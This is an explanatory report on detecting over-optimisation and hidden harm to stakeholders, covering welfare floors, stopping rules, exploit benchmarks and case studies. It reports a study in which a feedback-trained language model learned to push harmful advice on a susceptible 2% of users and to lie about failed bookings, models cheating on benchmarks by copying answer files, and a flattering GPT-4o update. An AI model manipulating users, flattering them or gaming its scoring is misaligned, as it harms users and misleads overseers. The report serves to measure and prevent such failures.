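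Before seeing any results, the team should set a limit on the loss each stakeholder can be asked to tolerate, in units that suit that stakeholder, such as one extra upheld complaint per 10,000 articles. If the team waits, it can easily choose a limit that the results already meet. The people who would bear the loss should have a say in the limit, since operators may be too willing to accept losses that fall on others. With a limit of 0.10 for every group, the news site would have failed its own test at point 3.

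### What an average hides

Suppose an update gives 98% of users a gain of 0.05 and costs the other 2% a loss of 1.0. The average change is

0.98 · 0.05 − 0.02 · 1.0 = +0.029.

The average would stay positive until the 2% lost more than 2.45 each. Some other common summaries hide the harm too:

| Summary of the change | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | +0.029 |
| Median | +0.05 |
| 5th percentile | +0.05 |
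| 1st percentile | −1.0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −0.37 |
| Share of users losing more than 0.10 | 2% |

The 5th percentile looks fine because the harmed group is smaller than 5%. The average of the worst 5%, known in finance as expected shortfall, includes everyone in that tail and so reflects the loss. The last row is the easiest to explain to people outside the team, but it does not show how large the losses are, so it makes sense to report it alongside the expected shortfall.

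To calculate these figures, the team needs to know how much each person's outcome changed. Comparing the spread of outcomes before and after can miss harm. If half of the users move from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other half from 0.6 to 0.4, every percentile stays the same, although half of the users have lost 0.2. An experiment that shows each person only one version has the same limitation. In that case, the team can group people by something it recorded before the experiment, such as age or past use, and compare the two versions within each group.

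A report also needs to identify the group that ends up worst off and the group that lost the most, because they may not be the same group. A rich group can lose a great deal and still be better off than a poor group that lost nothing.

### Sampling small groups

A random sample of 1,000 users contains about 20 of the harmed 2%, usually between 12 and 29. If losses within the group vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average loss has a standard error of 0.11 with 20 people from the group and 0.02 with 500. A larger random sample mainly makes the team more certain of the misleading average of +0.029, which is already about six standard errors above zero with 1,000 users.

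Oversampling people who are likely to be harmed finds more cases for the same sample size. Suppose 2% of users are harmed, and a warning sign, such as an earlier complaint or very heavy use, applies to 10% of all users and 80% of those harmed. Then 16% of users with the sign are harmed, compared with 0.4% of the rest. A sample of 500 from each group would include about 82 harmed people, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 1,000. The 500 without the sign are still necessary, because harmed people whom the sign misses can only be found among them.

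The overall average must then weight each part by its share of the population, here 10% and 90%. Without those weights, the sample average would be a loss of 0.04 instead of the true gain of 0.029.

If a sample contains no harm at all, the rule of three gives a limit on how common the harm could still be. When each person has a probability p of harm, the probability of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

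p = 3/n.

With no harm among 1,000 random users, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, which on a site with a million users still allows 3,000 victims. The limit is much weaker for a small group. If the sample includes 20 members of a vulnerable group and none suffered harm, the rate within that group could still be about 14%. (For samples this small, 3/n is slightly too high.)

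The rule assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every harm they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Manipulation of a susceptible minority

A harmed minority can be hard to find when the system treats them differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Some conversations resembled therapy, and others covered travel bookings, advice on risky actions, and politics.

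When all the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned harmful behaviour in every setting, despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged users to take drugs, for example, and told them that failed bookings had succeeded. For a more realistic test, the researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting open to manipulation. The background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice.

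A simplified calculation explains why training favours a model that encourages only susceptible users. Suppose these users are 2% of the total and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone earns 98% approval, one that encourages everyone earns 2%, and one that tells the two groups apart earns 100%. If training moved the model from honesty with everyone to telling the groups apart, the operators would see approval rise by two points while every susceptible user received harmful advice.

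Standard tests did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores for toxicity and for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, were no different from the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. The researchers also removed conversations that a second model judged harmful. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead.

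Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the kinds of conversation the model was trained on, since general tests may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Usually only the developer can do this. A judge model detected the open encouragement in the therapy conversations but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice tasks.

The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a minority of susceptible users, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined the susceptible users' ratings. Paid evaluators are harder to target in this way than users a chatbot remembers, because the model normally knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate its answer.

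The closest public case since then is an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The company later explained that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its offline tests and user trials had looked good. The flattery was widespread, so the case supports the warning about user feedback more than the finding about a targeted minority.

### Health costs as a proxy for need

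In health care, researchers have measured harm to one group with data on real patients. Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to select those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. It predicted each patient's health care costs for the coming year as a proxy for need, and its inputs did not include race.

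The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3% of risk scores qualified for the extra care automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same risk score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

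Checking the proxy's accuracy separately for each race would not have exposed this. In the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination as possible reasons. A report on harm to each stakeholder therefore has to include a measure of what that stakeholder needs, as well as the proxy's accuracy.

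The researchers used two methods to estimate the effect of correcting the problem. In the first, they replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the second, they trained new programs on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

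The second figure is lower because a program still has to predict illness from insurance claims, whereas the first method used patients' actual illnesses and moved people directly. The second is therefore a better guide to what a developer could gain just by changing the target. The change is a disadvantage for anyone who mainly wants to find expensive patients, because the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs with the cost predictor but 12.1% with the illness predictor.

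Doctors made the final decisions for most patients but corrected little of the bias. The table compares their choices with simulated alternatives for a programme of the same size.

| Way of choosing patients | Share who were Black |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
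| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to develop a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

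The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect reference too. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may be sicker than the count suggests, which would make the true gap larger. The study also measured harm against an allocation by need and had no data on who received extra care previously. It shows that Black patients received less than their health justified, but not whether they were better off before the program. If the older system had been just as unequal, a comparison with it would have shown no harm.

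### Engagement, stated preferences and the other side

Asking users what they want can reveal harm that engagement data miss, but it may not protect anyone else. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranking program of Twitter, now X, which selected tweets that users were likely to engage with. For each of 806 US users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from that program and, as a baseline, the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

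Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They rated how the tweets made them feel, including about people on the other side of politics (their political out-group), and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like them. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group in the tweets | +0.24 |
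| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting more such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

A single satisfaction score would have shown a small benefit, but splitting it by topic shows that users liked the political tweets the program selected less than the baseline's. Twitter's own experiments had found that the program increased engagement, measured as time spent on the site, even though users did not want those political tweets.

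Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by that user's stated preference and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and hostile than the engagement program's, but almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers felt no better about that side than they had with the engagement program.

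Members of an out-group have a stake in what readers see about them, but a measure of readers' wishes doesn't include theirs. Improving that measure therefore did little for them. Breaking ties between equally preferred tweets in favour of those without hostility to an out-group sharply reduced hostile content, and readers did not see more content from their own side.

The audit recorded readers' feelings immediately after each tweet. It did not measure how they later treated anyone, so it offers only indirect evidence of harm to the other political side. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the other side. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and a platform could re-rank far more than 20 tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026)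 have since compared the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users say they hold. Their paper, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, traces the mismatch to conflicts between values in engagement itself.

### Welfare floors

Once a team can measure each party's loss, it can build a limit on that loss into the optimisation. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, do this with welfare floors, which are minimum values for each person's welfare. They describe person n's preferences by a list of weights θₙ on features of the possible choices. A second list, ψ, summarises how far the system's choices favour each feature across the cases it will meet. The person's welfare is then

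Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

which is zero for a system that picks at random between the two options in each case. The system maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person. The floor bₙ can take several forms:

- Zero, so that nobody does worse than with random choices.
- The person's welfare under a reference system, such as the current one.
- Minus a small share of the best outcome that person could get. With a share of 5%, someone whose best possible welfare is 2 can fall to −0.1.
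- The highest minimum that the system can guarantee to everybody at once.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result is the same as maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. A team can therefore set a limit on losses, which people can easily discuss, and calculate the weights from it.

Their setting is linear, but the same thing happens on the news site. Suppose the program still maximises a + b but must keep c above a floor.

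| Floor for the people written about | Proxy (a + b) | Total (a + b + c) | Weight on c that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 (the baseline) | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.82 |

Guaranteeing the first 0.20 lowers the proxy by only 0.03. A floor at the baseline lowers it by 0.19 but brings the total within 0.01 of its best possible value, even though the proxy still omits the people written about. To enforce any of these floors, the operators must be able to measure c, even if only roughly.

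Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The last dataset included 2,387 people. Some of them ended up worse off than with random choices when the system maximised total welfare, and also when it learned from everyone's pooled ratings, as in standard RLHF. With floors, nobody fell below the limit. Average welfare dropped as the floors rose, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

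These results depend on estimated preferences. The researchers calculated welfare from a model with 15 features, fitted to an average of 57 comparisons per person. It predicted about three-quarters of the choices held back for testing. The floors hold exactly within that model, but a person whose preferences the model describes badly could still be harmed. The method also assumes that the team knows which cases the system will meet, and it protects only people whose preferences are in the data.

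### When utilities cannot be compared

Each party has its own measure, and the team can express each loss as a multiple of the limit it set for that party. If publishers' loss is half their limit and the loss to the people written about is three times theirs, the second result needs attention whatever the units. Much of the procedure therefore avoids comparing a reader's boredom with the distress of someone an article misrepresents, a comparison that critics may call impossible.

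Floors set as a share of each person's best outcome also need no common scale, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles their floor too. But these floors let everyone lose the same percentage, whether a minor convenience or their health is at stake.

The comparison cannot be avoided entirely. Wojtowicz and colleagues still add up people's welfare to choose among the outcomes that satisfy every floor, and identifying the worst-off group requires a common scale. Setting the limits involves a similar judgement, although the people affected can at least see and dispute it.

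### When some party always loses

Like the dominance check, a limit of zero loss for everyone gives each party a veto. For example, the publishers of articles with false headlines could stop the news site from dropping those articles. This limit can leave very little room for change. When two people want opposite things in every case and care equally about each case, one person's gain is always the other's loss, so neither can do better than they would under random choices unless the other does worse.

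A tolerable loss above zero removes some of these vetoes. Another option that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe is to let the limit grow with the benefit to others. With a parameter γ between 0 and 1, a person may lose an amount that satisfies

(1 − γ) · loss ≤ γ · gain in average welfare.

The rule allows no losses at γ = 0, and at γ = 0.5 it allows nobody to lose more than the average gain. In the earlier example, the average gain was 0.029 and the harmed users lost 1.0 each, so the rule would allow the update only if γ were at least 0.97. Few people would knowingly agree to lose more than 30 times what the average person gains.

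Some losses are still justified, as with the misleading publishers. When a party's loss exceeds the limit, the team can explain why that party should bear it, offer compensation or look for another design. The team can't do any of this if it looks only at an average that hides the loss.

### When groups are drawn to find or hide harm

The result for a group depends on how broadly it is defined. In the example with 98% and 2% of users, if all the harmed users belonged to an age group containing half the population, that group would still show an average gain of 0.008. If they all belonged to a group containing a tenth of the population, that group would show an average loss of 0.16. A team could therefore make its report more reassuring by choosing broad groups.

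Someone determined to find harm can keep dividing the population until a group shows a loss by chance. With 20 independent groups, no real effects and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Milli and colleagues limited this problem by publishing their list of outcomes and their analysis plan in advance. They tested 26 outcomes and corrected for the number of tests.

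A team can choose its main stakeholder groups before collecting data, with advice from the people affected, and publish results for every group. It should still search for harm to other groups, because nobody can predict every group that will be harmed. If the search finds such harm, the team should test for it again on fresh data before treating it as established.

Demographic groups are a sensible starting point but may not match the pattern of harm. They worked in the study of health costs, where the gap was between racial groups. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the susceptible users differed from the others in the character traits implied by their background descriptions, so a breakdown by age or sex might not have revealed the harm. A team can also measure harm to the individuals who lost most, whatever groups they belong to, then read their cases and look for what they have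 in common.

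## Watching for the turn and deciding when to stop

The measures so far each evaluate one version of a system. To find when the true objective starts to fall, a team has to repeat them during optimisation and decide in advance which results will make it stop.

### A monitoring routine

1. Save a copy of the system, known as a checkpoint, before optimisation starts and at regular intervals afterwards.
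2. Score every checkpoint on the proxy, the reference measure and each stakeholder's measure, with the same test cases each time.
3. Plot the scores against a measure of optimisation pressure, such as √KL.
4. Before the first run, write down the stopping conditions, who applies them and how to choose the checkpoint to go back to.

A fall in the true objective can be seen only after it has happened, so a team that keeps only the latest version can stop optimising but can't return to a version from before the fall. The team still needs a separate reference measure reserved for deciding whether to release.

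On the news site, we can treat the five points as checkpoints and ignore noise for now. Three possible rules stop the program at different times:

| Stopping rule | Stops at | Utility of the people written about by then |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy gains less than 0.02 in one step | Point 5 | 0 |
| Total utility falls twice in a row | Point 4 | 0.10 |
| Any group is more than 0.10 below its baseline | Point 3 | 0.30 |

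The rule for single groups triggers first here because the whole loss is in one group. If all three groups had slipped 0.05 below their baselines, the total would have fallen by 0.15 without any group crossing its limit. A team therefore needs a rule for the total as well as one for single groups.

### How many comparisons it takes to see a fall

Real scores are noisy. Suppose a team tracks its system's win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the system's answer to the baseline's. The rate is 60% at one checkpoint, and the team wants to notice if it drops to 57% at a later one. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). If each checkpoint answers different prompts, the number of comparisons needed per checkpoint is

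n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. This gives about 4,230, and the usual correction for counting whole wins raises it to about 4,300.

| Fall from 60% | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 410 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,300 |
| 1 point | 38,000 |

With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, a team would detect the three-point fall only 16% of the time, so finding no significant change would be weak evidence that there was no fall. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of language-model tests, warns that a small test set can only support claims about large differences.

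Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of prompts needed, because prompts on which nothing changes add no noise. If the two checkpoints get different results on only 20% of prompts, about 1,740 prompts are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for such paired tests that also accounts for how many answers the team samples per question.

Testing many checkpoints further increases the number of comparisons needed, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. A team that runs 20 tests and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% can allow each test a 0.25% risk. If it uses different prompts at each checkpoint, it then needs about 8,100 comparisons per checkpoint to detect the three-point fall.

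The upward bias in a measured peak can be nearly as large as the fall a team is looking for. Suppose the true win rate stays at 60% and the team scores 20 checkpoints on 1,000 separate comparisons each. The highest reading will be about 62.9% on average, so the last checkpoint will seem almost three points worse than the peak. Even with 4,300 comparisons each, the highest reading will be about 1.4 points too high on average.

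The medical scores that Yang and colleagues reported may contain some of this bias. The peak score is the highest of about 30 readings, while the late-training score is an average over many checkpoints, so noise could explain part of the three-point difference between them. Noise could hardly explain the drop of more than 20 points in the science scores.

Most teams can't afford thousands of expert judgements per checkpoint. They can instead score every checkpoint with a cheaper judge and send answers to experts when that judge's scores start to fall. They should also send some answers to experts at fixed intervals, in case the cheaper judge shares the proxy's errors and the judge's scores never fall.

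### Stopping without measuring the true objective

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true objective during optimisation. It relies on their geometric picture, in which each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. The team using the rule has to supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

Let φ be the angle between the system's next step and the proxy's direction, and ‖M‖ the size of the proxy reward, counting only the part that policies can affect. The step then raises the proxy by ‖M‖ cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further θ away from the step. It falls if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The team should therefore stop before the first step for which

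proxy gain / distance moved < ‖M‖ sin θ.

With a limit of 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so optimisation stops once a step's gain per unit of distance is less than half the maximum possible gain.

The same geometry applies to the news site if we use the utilities a, b and c as coordinates. The angle between the proxy a + b and the true objective a + b + c is 35.3°, and ‖M‖ is √2, so the threshold is 0.82.

| Step | Proxy gain | Distance moved | Gain per unit of distance |
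|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.218 | 1.38 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.22 | 0.294 | 0.75 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.08 | 0.208 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.14 |

The rule stops the program at point 2, where the total is highest, although nobody has calculated the total. But this works only because the distance includes the change in c. Operators who recorded only readers and publishers would get the highest possible value, 1.41, for every step and would never stop.

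The result also depends on the limit. At 30°, the threshold drops to 0.71 and the program continues to point 3. At 80°, the threshold rises to 1.39 and the site never leaves its baseline. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the real angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. A limit that is too high is safe but gives up reward. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the way the proxy was learned.

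The rule chooses the best stopping point in the worst case only if the proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks as optimisation continues. Otherwise, the program may stop at a poor point, but it still avoids a drop in the true objective.

In their simulated worlds, the rule prevented every drop. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and fewer than a fifth of those cases had a drop to prevent. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. In large systems, estimating how far behaviour has moved also takes a lot of computation, and the estimates are noisy.

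### Stopping when test scores fall

A team that can measure the true objective during training has the simpler option of stopping when scores on a held-out test (one not used in training) keep falling. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule for a company that runs many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The rule ends a job after two consecutive falls in its test score and keeps the best checkpoint.

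They simulated the whole workload, without training any models. In the main experiment, 80% of the 200 jobs used RLHF. In about 60% of these RLHF jobs, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it rose to the end, apart from noise. The stopping rules had no information about which RLHF jobs would decline. The researchers compared their rule with one that stopped every RLHF job at a fixed stage and another that stopped a job when its training loss, the quantity that the training program minimises, levelled off.

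| Rule | Planned compute saved | Stopped jobs that were over-optimising (precision) | Over-optimising jobs stopped (recall) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF job at 50% | 46.5% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% | 31.7% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 3.2% | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two falls in the test score | 9.9% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

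The crudest rule saved the most compute, nearly five times as much as the test-score rule, because it also ended the jobs that were still improving. Its precision equals the share of RLHF jobs that over-optimise, so it dropped to 20% when the researchers lowered that share to 20%. The test-score rule still had a precision of 89% at that share.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 64.5% as a share of healthy RLHF jobs, but a rule that stops every RLHF job must stop 100% of the healthy ones. The figure is consistent with a share of all jobs that were not over-optimising, including other kinds of training. If that is what it measures, the test-score rule stopped slightly more than 1.5% of healthy RLHF jobs.

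The loss failed as a signal because it levelled off at about the same stage in both kinds of job. The researchers built the simulation that way to match what they regard as typical RLHF training. They also built the healthy jobs so that only noise could make their scores fall, which favours the researchers' rule. The comparison therefore explains why each signal should work or fail, but the 98% is weak evidence of performance on real training runs. Zhang and colleagues say the main evidence still missing is a test on real records.

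In the simulation, testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of compute, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. The rule stopped fewer jobs when it required more falls in the score. With a test after every 15% of training, it stopped 93 jobs when it required two falls, 57 when it required three and only 2 when it required four, because few tests remain once the score has peaked.

The rule became gradually less reliable as noise increased. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, about what a test of 100 yes-or-no questions would produce, precision was 91% and recall was 89%. At 0.12, precision fell to 81% and recall to 70%. The simulated noise was independent from one checkpoint to the next, and the researchers expect more false alarms if real noise is correlated across checkpoints.

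Another weakness is that the rule ignores the size of each fall. Scores of 60, 40, 41, 39 and 40 would never trigger it, because each small rise resets the count, even though the score has dropped by a third from its peak. Yet two tiny falls in a row would be enough. Adding a limit on the drop from the peak fixes the first problem, and ignoring falls smaller than the noise reduces the second.

### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

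Some teams may prefer a diagnostic that combines the proxy and the true score in one number. *Better Call Reward* tested the regret gap and the correlation between the two scores over a moving window of outputs. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Each answer's true score was +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing.

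| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Most of the damage came from missing answers. The model filled its 256-token limit with text that earned reward, and it had been instructed to put its answer at the end, where the limit may have cut it off. The last row is weak evidence that the model could still reason, because it rests on only about 35 answers after training.

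The average true score barely changed during this collapse. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about +0.04. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both score close to zero, so the curve recorded during training was flat.

The rolling correlation stayed near zero for most of training and ended at −0.020. This was a good reason to distrust the proxy, but there was no clear turn to show when to stop. The final value can't be distinguished from zero, because with a window of 128 outputs, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.1 or more in either direction.

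A flat true score makes the problem worse. If the model answers only 11% of questions, about 14 of the 128 outputs have a nonzero score, and the correlation depends on those few. Noise in the reference also lowers the correlation. If the reference's random error has the same variance as the true objective, a real correlation of 0.60 will be measured as about 0.42, even if the proxy has not changed.

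The regret gap at time t is

[P(t) − P(0)] − α · [T(t) − T(0)],

where P and T are the smoothed proxy and true scores. The scaling factor α was the covariance of P and T divided by the variance of T, both taken from the first tenth of training. The gap ended at 1.10, meaning that the proxy had risen by about 1.1 more than the true score could explain.

This calibration assumes that the proxy and the true score rise together at first. But on a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy was already falling in that first tenth, from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. If the true score is flat during calibration, α is mostly noise. If it falls, α can become negative and the gap can hide later damage. For example, if the proxy rises by 0.25 while the true score falls by 0.10, α is −2.5. If the proxy has later risen by 1.0 and the true score has fallen by 0.4, the gap is 1.0 − (−2.5)(−0.4),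 or zero.

A team can avoid these failures by plotting the two scores separately, since it needs both to calculate either diagnostic anyway. In this case, counting unanswered questions would have revealed the problem sooner than any combined score.

### Counting exploits

Another approach is to count how often a system cheats. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with a benchmark for reward hacking, which records how often AI agents exploit flaws in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

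Differences of this size are useful for choosing a model, but even the lowest rate can lead to frequent exploits. Gray Swan recommends aiming for very close to 0%, because agents encounter opportunities for exploits many times a day. If an agent had 50 opportunities a day and behaved as it did in the benchmark, the chance of at least one exploit per day would be 33% at a rate of 0.8% and 88% at a rate of 4.1%.

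The rate also depends on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 slightly older models multi-step tasks, such as finding certain records in a large log. In one run, a model found a file containing the answers and copied them. The grader marked the result correct, and the benchmark separately logged an exploit. When Thaman protected the files and the scoring, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). A team that tightens its test environment may therefore see fewer exploits from a model that is just as likely to cheat when it can.

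The exploit rate rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks. Two models with no exploits on the standard versions had rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones, though neither increase is significant by itself. Cheating may become more attractive when honest work takes longer, so a rate measured on easy tests can understate the rate on difficult work.

Detectors can also miss exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic detector had passed and found no exploits, but by the rule of three, up to 6% of such runs could contain one. That would be nearly as many exploits as the detector found. False positives also occur. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* counted a hack whenever a program passed a weak set of tests but failed a stronger one, and many of these "hacks" turned out to be honest attempts with bugs.

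Even a perfect count of exploits would not measure harm. It would give skipping a minor check the same weight as falsifying a medical record, and it would not show who bears the consequences. The people written about on the news site lose everything, but the program never breaks a rule or tampers with its score, so its exploit rate would be zero at all five points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Exploit counts are best used alongside the reference and stakeholder measures, to find flaws in the tests and the training reward.

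### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had conflicting metrics when it decided to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the release.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
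| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. But the release process did not test for sycophancy, and the experts who tested the update by hand did not explicitly flag it. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well.

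The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. The update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, so the test shared the proxy's main weakness. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

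The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

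OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider a trial phase for volunteers. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Most importantly, it committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy.

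The commitment does not specify how strong an expert's doubt must be to delay a release. If every vague doubt could block a release, few updates would reach users. A team can agree beforehand that a doubt shared by several testers triggers a short delay and a specific test. In this case, the testers could have written a few hundred messages in which users describe bad plans or mistaken beliefs, then compared the old and new models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. If such a warning is right one time in ten, and the test would catch the problem, the delay is worthwhile whenever a bad release would do more than ten times as much harm as waiting.
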